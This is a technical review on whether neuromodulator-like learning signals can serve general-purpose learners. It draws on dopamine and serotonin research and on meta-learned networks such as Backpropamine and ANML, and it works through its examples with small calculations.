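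The same rule learned at least 32 patterns at once when it used a separate average for each pattern, although Frémaux and colleagues had chosen patterns that a single set of connections could produce. Practising one task at a time, in blocks of 500 trials, also removed the problem, because a simple average then tracks the current task.

This supports the claim that a broadcast signal is not enough for learning several tasks together, but only for some learning rules. The study also tested R-max, a rule that subtracts the firing expected from the neuron's current voltage, so its trace averages zero. The bias is therefore zero whatever the baseline, and R-max learned several patterns without separate averages. Separate averages still improved its performance by reducing random variation in the weight changes.

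### Where the knowledge of the room can go

Several changes to the two-room agent would fix its mistake. They vary in where they put the knowledge that the workshop is different, and each has a drawback.

**Give the rule the context as an input.** It is not enough to give the network separate neurons for "unfamiliar object in the pantry" and "unfamiliar object in the workshop". The workshop neuron now has its own connection to "approach", but the trace is still 0.5 and the surprise is still +1, so the rule strengthens it. The context has to affect the update itself, for example through a factor c that is +1 in the pantry and −1 in the workshop:

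$$\Delta w = c \times M \times e$$

This gives the correct values, +0.5 and −0.5. But the designer, or another part of the agent, now has to identify the room and apply the right sign. With ten yes-or-no features that could each matter, there are 1,024 possible contexts to handle.

*Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* (Poschl, 2026) calls separate settings for every situation intractable and proposes a small set of reusable profiles, mixed according to the agent's beliefs about its situation. In the two-room example, an agent 80% sure that it is in the pantry would use c = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and one that thought both rooms equally likely would use c = 0 and learn nothing. This requires fewer settings when many situations share a profile, but the agent still needs the right profiles and a way to infer its situation.

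A designer who knows how contexts relate to one another can help a network generalise to new ones. In *Walking the Weight Manifold*, Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues (2025) made a network's weights vary smoothly with the angle of a rotated image. This network handled unseen angles better than one that received the angle as an ordinary input. The researchers supplied the angle and knew beforehand that rotations form a loop.

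Neuromodulators might themselves provide the context. The neuroscientist Ann Kennedy, interviewed by Middlebrooks (2025), describes them as "almost like a context signal" that makes a network behave differently under different conditions. One chemical could then serve as c while another carries the learning signal, but some mechanism would still have to raise the first chemical's level in the workshop and not in the pantry.

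The agent could use several signals, such as one for surprises that call for approach and another for surprises that call for avoidance. The sender then has to tell the two apart before broadcasting. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, Byrnes describes the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells and other cues, where each output neuron has more or less its own dopamine signal. He estimates that this takes at least one dopamine neuron for each dimension of the output, so a circuit with 47 independent outputs needs 47 signals. The sender also needs the correct response in hindsight, which is much harder to determine for operating an unfamiliar machine than for flinching or salivating.

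Each circuit could respond to the same signal in its own way. If different cells control approach in the two rooms, the workshop cells could have receptors that make a +1 weaken approach. The Allen Institute's *hundreds of small molecules known as neuromodulators might influence how we learn* reports that receptors for neuromodulators seem highly specific to different types of neuron, so brains may have the variety this requires. But evolution or a designer has to give each cell the right receptors in advance, and that assignment does not cover a third room that needs its own response. The scheme also fails if the same cells control approach in both rooms.

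Li and colleagues note that the modulating factor can be hand-designed or learned by backpropagation. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes a network trained in the second way, with separate modulating parameters for individual neurons. Training could teach a modulator that surprise has a different use in the workshop, if its inputs distinguish the rooms and its training includes both. The modulator's weights would store this knowledge, but another signal, such as total error or reward, has to train them, and that signal must already be right in both rooms. Even then, the modulator may respond incorrectly in a room unlike those in training.

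### A changing signal from an unchanging formula

The best reply is that a context-dependent signal does not need a context-dependent rule. If an agent expects a reward of 3 and receives 5, the prediction error is +2. If it expects 8 and receives 5, the error is −3. The same reward produces signals of opposite sign, but in both cases the agent subtracts the expected reward from the received one, and it would do the same in a new game or building.

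Someone who recorded only the rewards and the signals might conclude that the signal means different things in different places, but would find a single formula after recording the expectations too. The signal depends on the context because its inputs do. A context-dependent formula would itself have to change from place to place, such as from "received minus expected" in the pantry to "expected minus received" in the workshop.

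Suppose the food in the pantry is worth +1, an injury in the workshop is worth −1, and the initial expectation is 0. The prediction errors are then +1 and −1, and the changes are +0.5 and −0.5. Both changes are right, although the rule contains no information about rooms, because the prediction error preserves the difference between the outcomes that the surprise signal discarded.

However, an agent that uses one connection for both rooms would strengthen it by 0.5 in the pantry and weaken it by 0.5 in the workshop, for no net change. It therefore needs separate neurons for the two rooms. Separate neurons did not help with a surprise signal, but they do with a prediction error, because the agent can use the same formula in both rooms to learn a value for each from its own experience. Its knowledge of the room is now in how it represents its situation and what it has learned to expect there.

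This takes much less design work, because nobody has to specify in advance what each room requires. Instead, the agent has to learn from experience, and may have to injure itself in the workshop first. It also has to recognise that the rooms are different, and Frémaux and Gerstner point out that standard reinforcement learning theory does not explain how neurons come to represent the agent's state usefully. The reward also has to be right in both rooms, which the formula cannot ensure.

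Learning the expectations is a further difficulty. The standard rule in the 2010 simulations could not have learned its own separate averages, because it works only once they are accurate. Frémaux and colleagues conclude that another learning method has to supply them. The temporal difference method is one candidate, since it learns from the errors that disrupt the standard rule.

Recordings give this reply some support. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons signalled errors in the same way whether the animal had learned a cue's value directly or inferred it. But *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues, 2016) found that when rewards were plentiful, mice's dopamine neurons responded to unpleasant events with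 an extra quick burst that masked the prediction error.

Surprise can also transfer if it sets the learning rate and the prediction error sets the direction. A surprise of 1 then makes the agent learn quickly in both rooms, towards approach in the pantry and towards avoidance in the workshop. The two-room case therefore counts against using surprise to set the direction of learning, but not against Doya's idea of a general control on learning speed.

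### What remains of the argument

Some neuromodulator-like signals can serve a general-purpose learner. A prediction error uses the same formula in every context, and a signal that controls learning speed can be useful wherever the environment changes. The argument does hold when the right update depends on a fact that neither the signal nor local activity reflects. A rule that uses only those two things can't make that update reliably, so some part of the learner has to represent the fact.

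This limit also applies to backpropagation. A network trained that way would fail too if it received identical inputs in the pantry and the workshop but had to produce opposite actions. Broadcast signals have an additional weakness because some rules that use them need an accurate baseline for each task, as the simulations with several patterns showed.

There are also possibilities between a narrow mechanism and a whole brain. The simulated network that learned 32 patterns needed only 32 stored averages, which is a small addition. But the program identified the pattern for the network on every trial, and the network had no average for a 33rd pattern. An agent in an open-ended environment would have to recognise new contexts and decide which old ones they resemble, and only measurement can show how much machinery that takes.

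In animals, researchers would need to measure whether a given type of cell changes its connections in the same direction whenever dopamine, recent activity and the cell's own state are the same. They would also need to fit one prediction-error formula in some contexts and test it in others, changing only the animal's expectations. If the formula also had to change, the learning rule itself would depend on context.

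For artificial agents, researchers could compare four versions of a learner on contexts not used for tuning: one with the modulating signal, one with information about the context, one with both and one with neither. If context information alone did as well as both together, the modulating signal would add nothing. Researchers could then increase the number of contexts from ten to a thousand and count how many extra settings the learner needed to maintain its performance. The result would favour the critics if this count rose in step with the number of contexts, and the engineers if it levelled off.

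## Do dopamine and serotonin carry one message throughout the brain?

Neuroscientists have tested whether dopamine signals match the prediction-error formula in different tasks and brain areas. They have also used light to switch dopamine neurons on or off at chosen moments to see what an animal then learns. They know much less about serotonin, and the findings support several different interpretations.

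### What dopamine neurons have in common

The classic dopamine response depends on little besides expected reward. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that dopamine neurons fire after a picture, sound or touch that predicts a reward, regardless of where it appears or whether the animal responds with its arm, mouth or eyes. The response grows with the size and probability of the reward but doesn't distinguish between them, so a certain 0.2 ml of juice and an even chance of 0.4 ml should produce the same response. A 2019 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes the prediction-error response as so uniform that neurons differ in only one number.

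*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* compared 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area with 25 in the substantia nigra, the brain's two main sources of dopamine. The two groups responded almost identically while animals learned that a cue predicted a reward.

Part of the formula seems to be built into the brain's wiring. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* stimulated D1 neurons, one of the two main types of output neuron in the striatum, and measured how dopamine neurons responded. If the D1 neurons' activity stands for value, the formula without a reward is γV(next) − V(now). With a γ of 0.9, steady stimulation that holds the value at 10 should give 9 − 10 = −1, and holding it at 20 should give −2. The dopamine response did settle at a negative level, and faster stimulation made it more negative. In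 most recordings, researchers have to guess what the animal expected, but here they set the input themselves. The result covers a single loop between the midbrain and one part of the striatum.

### One formula with many inputs

The evidence that dopamine neurons all carry the same message came mainly from simple tasks. *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (2019) used a harder one, in which mice made decisions while moving through a virtual maze. A microscope recorded the activity of more than 300 neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Different groups of neurons responded to different things, such as what the mouse saw or how it moved, and neighbouring neurons tended to belong to the same group. The groups responded more alike when the reward came.

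A model can explain this and keep the formula if each dopamine neuron computes its prediction error from only some features of the situation, depending on its inputs. Suppose one neuron receives visual information, and a picture raises its value estimate from 2 to 5. With γ = 0.9, its error is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Another neuron receives only the animal's position, where the estimate stays at 4, so its error is −0.4. Someone recording both would see the first respond to the picture and the second barely change, although both follow the same rule. When juice arrives, the reward r is added to both errors and the responses become similar.

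The model predicts that dopamine neurons respond to the same features as the part of the striatum they supply. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found this match in the dorsomedial striatum, which receives direct input from the visual cortex and a specifically visual signal from its dopamine neurons. The match isn't conclusive, because the dopamine signal could also come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes vision. *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* describes a similar regional difference in mice that had to detect faint images. Dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum responded only to images on the opposite side of the body, while those in the ventral striatum responded to images on both sides.

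Dopamine signals also differ in how far into the future they reflect rewards. In monkeys, according to *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a discount factor of 0.66 best fitted one dopamine neuron, while a factor of 0.00 best fitted another closer to the surface of the midbrain, meaning that its signal reflected only the immediate reward. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that the time horizon shortens from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum.

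Such differences could be noise, or a side effect of the task. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with recordings of dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. The workshop version (Masset et al., 2023) reports that a neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in the other. The horizon therefore seems to be a property of the neuron, which is good evidence that a neuron keeps its formula when the task changes.

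Estimating value over several horizons preserves information that a single horizon loses. For example, a learner with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 can distinguish a reward of 10 five steps away from a reward of 6.56 one step away. Both have a value of 5.9 with a factor of 0.9, but their values are 0.31 and 3.28 with a factor of 0.5. An agent with several estimates could also become more patient by giving more weight to those with longer horizons. This would largely avoid the problem of outdated values that arose when Xu and colleagues' agent changed a single discount factor.

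The same approach works for reward size. Suppose a cue leads to either 2 or 6 drops of water with equal probability, so the average is 4. A neuron that weights positive and negative errors equally settles on an estimate of 4. One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles on 5, where the weighted errors balance, since 3 × (6 − 5) = 1 × (5 − 2). One with the opposite bias settles on 3. Machine-learning researchers call this distributional reinforcement learning, because the estimates together describe the spread of outcomes as well as the average. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) reports work by Margarida Sousa and others in which dopamine neurons together mapped possible rewards by size and timing.

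The striatum seems to store this spread of rewards. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained mice on cues whose rewards differed in average and, separately, in variance. Striatal activity reflected the variance. Of the two main types of striatal neuron, D1 neurons mostly represented the high end of the range of rewards and D2 neurons the low end. Destroying the dopamine supply disorganised this code but left the code for the average intact. This is hard to explain if dopamine only teaches average value.

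### A prediction error with no reward in it

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal that responds little to reward. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the matching port, left or right, to get a reward. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in two places. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when the reward came and dipped when it didn't, as the classic account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to the outcome but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

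Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the tail signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse took and how strongly the situation predicted it:

$$\delta_a = A - P(A)$$

Here A is 1 if the mouse takes the action and 0 if it doesn't, and P(A) is the predicted probability. At first P(A) might be 0.5, so a left turn gives an error of 0.5. Once the sound reliably leads to a left turn, P(A) might be 0.9 and the error 0.1.

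The recordings followed this pattern:

- The tail signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had chosen the same side for the same sound on the trial before.
- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, while the ventral signal for the cue shrank.
- It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual, although the ventral signal did.

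The researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail as mice left the centre port, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session the mice became biased towards that side. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no effect, nor did stimulating either area when the outcome came. Releasing dopamine in the tail also didn't make mice prefer or avoid a place.

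A learner with only this signal would repeat itself. If P(A) is its estimate and q is how often it actually takes the action, the average change in the estimate is

$$\langle \Delta P(A) \rangle = \alpha\,\big(q - P(A)\big)$$

where α is the learning rate. A mouse that chooses at random has q = 0.5 and P(A) = 0.5, so the average change is zero and it stays random. If reward learning has raised q to 0.8, the estimate starts to climb by 0.03 per trial at a learning rate of 0.1, and the habit builds up behind the rewarded choice. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, the action system alone never learned the task, the reward system alone did, and the two together learned faster. The mice behaved consistently with this. Those without dopamine in the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level, and switching off the tail's output neurons began to affect choices consistently only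 once a mouse was right more than 65% of the time.

The signal would work in any task that involves actions, but it can interfere with the flexibility that Reward Bases is designed to provide. It stores what the animal did, so the habit persists when the animal no longer wants the reward. In the corresponding part of the monkey striatum, such associations last more than 100 days without reinforcement. An agent with this signal would gain speed and stability but would need another mechanism to break the habit when its needs changed.

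### Identical bursts, different learning

Recording from a dopamine neuron shows what it signals but not what the signal does when it arrives. In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) kept the signal the same and varied where it went. They engineered rats so that a laser could activate dopamine neurons in either the ventral tegmental area or the substantia nigra. A light and tone came on for seven seconds, and the laser fired for the last five. The rats had 25 pairings in each session and never received food.

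Rats stimulated in the ventral tegmental area and rats stimulated in the substantia nigra both learned to move when the light cue appeared, mostly before the laser came on. Rats that received the cue and laser at separate times did not learn this. But the two stimulated groups learned different things about the cue. The ventral tegmental group came up close to the light, and later pressed a lever just to see it, with no laser. The substantia nigra group ran faster, often in circles, but never learned to approach the light and didn't press for it. When a nose poke turned on the laser directly, both groups worked about equally hard.

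Saunders and colleagues then stimulated only neurons that supplied a single part of the striatum. Stimulating those that supplied the core of the nucleus accumbens, in the lower front part of the striatum, made the cue attractive. Stimulating those that supplied the dorsal striatum made the rats turn in circles. When they stimulated neurons that supplied the accumbens' medial shell, the cue had no effect on the rats' behaviour, though these rats worked as readily as the others to receive the stimulation.

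Neurons in the two areas can respond almost identically to a cue and a reward, as the 27 and 25 recorded neurons did, and still drive different kinds of learning. The laser makes neurons fire in unnatural synchrony, which might exaggerate the difference. Animals sought laser stimulation of either area to a similar degree, but this similarity may also hide a difference. Fraser, Pribut and colleagues found that the two areas reinforce actions through separate processes, and that only the ventral tegmental area gave actions and cues lasting motivational value. If an engineer broadcasts one error to several modules, the modules will probably need different learning rules, or at least different functions.

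### Errors about flavour, order and noise

Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the number of reward drops or their flavour. The neurons fired more for extra drops and also for a new, equally good flavour, which should not happen if dopamine signalled only how much better or worse things went. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two parts of rats' striatum tracked errors in predicting reward, as well as errors in predicting neutral cues before any reward was involved.

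Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward, reversing the usual order. Animals learned to associate the two, and silencing dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue abolished these associations. The cue did not become unpleasant, as it might have if a drop in dopamine meant "worse than expected". Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

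A general teaching signal raises the problem of the two rooms again, even though it seems ideal for a general-purpose learner. If a burst can signal either "more" or "different", the learner can't tell from the burst alone which one applies. The feature-based model could solve this if separate neurons carry separate errors, for example one for each flavour. The published summaries of these experiments don't establish whether the same neurons carry both signals.

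Dopamine responses to unpleasant events are harder to fit into one formula. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction*, 16 rats heard a five-second tone and then six seconds of loud noise, 30 times. Dopamine in the accumbens core fell during the noise, and by the fifth pairing it was also falling during the tone. The signal followed how long the noise lasted, not how bad or unexpected it was, although the fall during the tone looks like ordinary prediction learning. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rises in response to threats such as a puff of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these threat responses in the same mice that had the action signal, and suspect that two genetically distinct groups of neurons carry the two signals.

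### Does dopamine look back for causes?

The most direct challenge to the prediction error account comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an animal that has just received something important searches its memory for what came before. It learns how often the cue preceded the reward, compares that with chance, and converts the result into a prediction. If all 10 rewards followed a cue and the animal saw 20 cues, the chance that a cue leads to a reward is 1 × 10/20 = 0.5. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining. The signal is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

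The two accounts agree on most classic experiments, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests on which they differ. They measured dopamine in the accumbens core of mice, where support for the prediction error was strongest. All 11 results favoured the causal account. Four of them show how the tests worked:

| Test | Prediction error | Looking for causes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
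| Sugar drops at random times, 12 seconds apart on average | Response shrinks slightly | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| Delay between cue and sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar stops following the cue | Response to cue falls to zero as licking stops | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| Two cues before sugar, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue onwards | No learning about the first cue | Learning mostly intact | Every mouse learned |

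The growing response in the first test is the hardest result to explain as a prediction error. A prediction error should be largest for the first, unexpected drop and only shrink as the mouse comes to expect sugar in this place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response didn't grow because they were slowly discovering that sugar tastes good.

However, the prediction-error formula only makes predictions once someone decides what counts as a separate state, and Jeong and colleagues tested it with conventional choices of state. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every alternative, but argue that the freedom to choose states makes the theory impossible to refute.

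*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, licking and the dopamine response to the cue both declined. When another cue announced them, neither changed. This result conflicts with the causal account, but a prediction-error model can reproduce it if the time between trials has its own states. Unannounced rewards then raise the value of waiting, which reduces the error at the cue. For example, if γV(cue) is 7 and the value of waiting rises from 1 to 4, the error falls from 6 to 3. If the extra rewards have their own cue, much of their value can attach to that cue instead of to waiting.

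Jeong and colleagues had run a similar test, with only unannounced rewards, and also saw the response decline. They counted this against the prediction error because the version they tested had no states outside the trial. The reply removes one of the 11 results from their case and adds a result against the causal account. The growing response to random sugar still needs an explanation. The hardwired loop is also evidence for the prediction error, but it shows only how one circuit transforms its input, and an animal could use such a circuit within a larger system that works backwards to identify causes.

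This dispute matters less to an engineer than to a neuroscientist, because both accounts describe a single rule that would apply in every task. They differ in what would transfer, since a prediction error depends on how the agent divides the world into states, whereas the causal rule needs a memory of events and a suitable timescale for looking back. Jeong and colleagues assume that animals set this timescale from the average time between rewards.

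### What serotonin might signal

Researchers haven't agreed on a formula for what serotonin signals. Older theories treated it as dopamine's opposite. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes one proposal that brief bursts of serotonin signal a punishment prediction error, and another that its slowly varying background level signals the average rate of punishment. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes a model from the same family in which the bursts have the same meaning but the background level tracks the average rate of reward.

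Newer proposals disagree about what kind of quantity serotonin is:

| Proposed role | Kind of signal | What a copy would do for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patience (Miyazaki and colleagues, 2014) | A learning setting | Make it wait longer for a delayed reward |
| Learning rate under uncertainty (Grossman and colleagues, 2022) | A learning setting | Change how fast it revises its estimates |
| Prospective value (Harkin and colleagues, 2025) | A value estimate | Tell it how much reward lies ahead |
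| Brake on reward learning (Cardozo Pinto and colleagues, 2025) | A learning signal that opposes dopamine | Weaken what it learns from a reward |

The first role matches Doya's 2002 mapping, and the second would give serotonin the role that Doya assigned to acetylcholine. The roles may be compatible, since an animal that expects more reward ahead has reason to wait for it. But an engineer has to choose among them, because a discount factor, a learning rate and a value enter the equations in different places.

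The idea that serotonin acts as a brake has had the most direct test. Robert Malenka, Daniel Cardozo Pinto and others at Stanford found that dopamine and serotonin fibres overlap in the back of the accumbens' medial shell. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine there rose and serotonin fell. To find out whether both changes mattered, the researchers engineered mice with one light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons and another in their serotonin neurons. The proteins respond to different colours, so one colour could blunt the dopamine response and another could activate the serotonin neurons, separately or together, while the mice learned that a tone and flashing light predicted sugar water.

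Changing the dopamine and serotonin systems together prevented the mice from learning, while changing one at a time only weakened learning, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*. Weiler's *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, from Stanford's neuroscience institute, gives a stronger version, in which the mice learned only when both systems worked normally. The two versions imply different formulas for combining the signals. Suppose the rise in dopamine contributes 2 to learning and the fall in serotonin contributes 1. If the contributions add, the mouse learns at strength 3 normally, 1 without the dopamine rise, 2 without the serotonin fall and 0 without either, which matches The Transmitter's version. In Weiler's version, each signal would have to gate the other, so that neither produces learning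 alone.

Mice with both systems changed also drank less sugar water, so the manipulation may have affected learning by making the reward less pleasant. In that case, serotonin's role would be closer to the reward r than to the learning rule. In a separate test in the accumbens core, mice preferred the part of a box where they received extra dopamine and reduced serotonin together to the parts where they received only one of the two.

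### Where the brake works

The follow-up study, in Nature Communications, traced the opposition between dopamine and serotonin to the cells that receive them. Harvard MCB's *Study Reveals Neural Circuit Behind the Brain’s Dopamine–Serotonin “Gas–Brake” System for Reward* explains that the researchers mapped serotonin receptors across the striatum and found that D2 neurons had many of the receptors through which serotonin excites a cell. Recordings confirmed that serotonin excited the same neurons that dopamine inhibited. When the researchers reduced one of these receptors, 2C, in D2 neurons, mice became more sensitive to the rewarding effects of cocaine.

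In this arrangement, neither chemical has to control the other's release, and a separate mouse experiment suggests that, over seconds, they mostly don't. Stimulating midbrain dopamine neurons raised dopamine in the striatum and left serotonin unchanged. Stimulating serotonin neurons raised serotonin but caused only small fluctuations in dopamine, with no lasting change in its level. The result is compatible with the brake but conflicts with some accounts of how it works. *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions*, a 2024 review, reports that 2C receptors reduce dopamine release in the dorsal striatum, and also that the two chemicals can act together to increase it. Experiments that use strong artificial stimulation may miss slower effects like these.

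*Serotonin inhibits low-threshold spike interneurons in the striatum* reports that serotonin inhibits one type of local neuron in the striatum, although it strongly excites two others. *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* found that mice in one genetically engineered line would work to stimulate their own serotonin neurons with light, which would be surprising if serotonin acted as a brake everywhere. Mice in another line wouldn't, and earlier laboratories had also obtained conflicting results. The results might differ because the light reached different neurons.

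Malenka doesn't think the brake is a general principle: "deep down, I don't believe that." In social behaviour, a rise in serotonin in the accumbens promotes contact with others. Neuroscientist Ilana Witten points out that serotonin also quiets bursts in the lateral habenula, an area that suppresses dopamine, so there it should lift that suppression instead of opposing dopamine. Peter Dayan, who helped to develop the older opponent theory, is somewhat encouraged that the brake appears in both the shell and the core of the accumbens, which usually work differently.

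### One formula, several formulas, or not yet known

The differences between dopamine neurons in features, time horizon and optimism all fit one formula with different inputs or settings. The correlation across two tasks is the best evidence for this, because it shows that a neuron keeps its setting when the context changes. An artificial agent could compute many such prediction errors with little extra design work, since each uses the same formula. The difference Saunders and colleagues found doesn't require a different formula either, because identical stimulation produced it. That difference lies in the circuits that receive dopamine, so an agent that copied only the signal would miss it.

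The action prediction error is harder to classify. Like the reward prediction error, it subtracts what was expected from what happened, but it uses the action instead of the reward and has no term for future reward. An agent that received it instead of a reward error could never learn the task, so for anyone building a learner it is a different signal. The opposite responses to unpleasant events in the accumbens core and the tail of the striatum probably also count as different signals, unless a single account of threat can explain both. Broadcasting only dopamine's reward error would therefore leave out at least one signal that dopamine carries.

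It is still unclear whether the shared formula is a prediction error or a search for causes, and whether the neurons that respond to a new flavour apply the reward formula to a different input. The evidence doesn't yet support any formula for serotonin that holds across brain areas. The brake has good experimental support in two neighbouring areas of one structure, but whether it excites or inhibits a cell depends on that cell's receptors, so an engineer who copied it would also have to choose its effect on each unit.

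## Do neuromodulated learning rules work on tasks they were not tuned for?

Engineers do not have to wait for neuroscientists to agree on what dopamine and serotonin signal. They can build a learner with a modulating signal, give it a task that nobody tuned it for, and measure how it does. A high score on its own reveals little, because almost any method does well on a task after enough adjustment to it. Four questions help to separate a rule that transfers from one that somebody fitted well:

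- Does it work on new tasks of the same family, such as a maze with the reward in a new place?
- Does it work on a different family of tasks, such as a card game after training on mazes?
- Does it beat a plain network that the researchers tuned just as hard? A new mechanism usually gets extra attention from its inventors, and the attention alone can produce a gain.
- Does the score fall when the researchers remove the modulator?

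Researchers can train a second network without the modulator, which shows whether the rest of the network can make up for its absence. They can also switch the modulator off in a trained network, which shows whether that network relies on it. The two tests can give different results because a network can rely heavily on a modulator that it could have learned to do without.

Mei and colleagues give a general form of meta-learning that makes the questions about new tasks more precise. Let ω stand for everything that controls learning, such as the learning settings or the weights of a modulator network, and let θᵢ be the weights that the learner acquires on task i. Training on N tasks then looks for

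$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega), \omega\big) \qquad\qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{task},i}(\theta, \omega)$$

where L_task is the error while learning a task and L_meta is the error on fresh data from the same task afterwards. An inner loop learns each task under the current ω, and an outer loop changes ω so that the inner loop ends up with better weights. To test the result, researchers freeze ω* and let the learner acquire weights for a task outside the N. If they draw that task from the same collection, success shows that the rule works within the collection. A task from another collection is a much harder test.

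### Training the modulator by gradient descent

Researchers first designed neuromodulated networks with simulated evolution, trying random changes and keeping the ones that helped. This worked for networks with hundreds of connections. In 2017, for example, Roby Velez and Jeff Clune used a diffusing signal to restrict learning to the connections relevant to the current task, which eliminated catastrophic forgetting in simple networks.

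Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, trained such networks by gradient descent for the first time, which made much larger ones practical. Each connection has a fixed part and a part that changes during use:

$$x_j(t) = \tanh\Big(\sum_i \big(w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij} H_{ij}(t)\big)\, x_i(t-1)\Big)$$

$$H_{ij}(t+1) = \text{clip}\big(H_{ij}(t) + M(t)\, x_i(t-1)\, x_j(t)\big)$$

x_i and x_j are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, w is the fixed weight, H is the changeable part, and α scales H. The clip function keeps H between −1 and 1. M is the modulating signal, which the network computes from its own activity.

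Suppose a connection has w = 0.3, α = 0.5 and H = 0, and the two activities are 0.8 and 0.5, with a product of 0.4. If M is 1, H becomes 0.4 and the connection's total strength rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If M is −1, the strength falls to 0.1, and if M is 0 it stays at 0.3. This is a three-factor rule in which the network itself controls when learning happens and in which direction.

Gradient descent adjusts w, α and the connections that produce M only between episodes. During an episode only H changes, and it resets to zero before the next one. The network therefore has to learn each episode's task through its own learning rule. In a second version, M acts on a fading eligibility trace instead of on current activity.

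In one task, the network saw pairs of cues and had to respond 1 if the pair contained the target cue and 0 otherwise. It received +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each episode used four new cues, each a random string of 20 bits, and the network had about 15 trials to work out which was the target. Both modulated versions learned to do this. A network with changeable connections but no modulator failed, as did an ordinary recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another.

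In another task, the network searched a maze for an invisible reward. The reward stayed in one place for an episode of 200 steps, and each time the network found it, the network was moved to a random square. Networks with a modulator collected more reward than those with changeable connections but no modulator. The walls were the same in every episode, so the network only had to adapt to a new reward location.

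The language experiment had the strictest controls. The networks predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard network (LSTM) | 104.26 |
| With changeable connections | 103.80 |
| With changeable connections and a modulator | 102.65 |
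| With changeable connections, a modulator and fading traces | 102.48 |

All four networks had 4.8 million parameters. Miconi and colleagues searched the same grid of 960 combinations of settings for each network, then trained it 16 times with the best combination. The total gain was 1.7%, mostly from adding the modulator. The further gain from the traces was too small to be statistically reliable. A network with 24.2 million parameters improved by a similar proportion, from 62.48 to 61.44, even though it used settings chosen for the standard version.

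The modulator therefore gave a small improvement in a fair comparison. But the experiments show little about transfer beyond one family of tasks, because the researchers trained a new set of weights, and so a new learning rule, for each of the three tasks. They also had to choose how widely to broadcast the signal. In early tests on language, one modulating neuron per layer did better than one for the whole network or one for every unit.

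### Using a second network as the modulator

In *Backpropamine* the network modulates itself, but another approach uses a separate modulator network. The best-known example is ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm), which Shawn Beaulieu, Nick Cheney and others published in 2020. Its modulator takes an image as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit in one layer of a second network, which classifies the image. Each unit's activity is multiplied by its number.

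The gate affects learning as well as the classifier's answer. The gradient for a connection leaving a unit is proportional to the unit's activity, so if the gate cuts an activity of 0.8 to 0.08, the connection changes a tenth as much and mostly keeps what it stored earlier. During meta-training, the classifier learns one class of handwritten character from a sequence of images, and the outer loop then adjusts the modulator to reduce the classifier's errors on both that class and a sample of others.

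After training, ANML learned up to 600 new classes of handwritten characters in sequence, over more than 9,000 updates, without catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary network trained this way forgets the early classes almost completely. This is strong evidence for transfer within a family of tasks, because the training data did not include those characters. However, the new characters were similar in many ways to the handwritten characters ANML had trained on.

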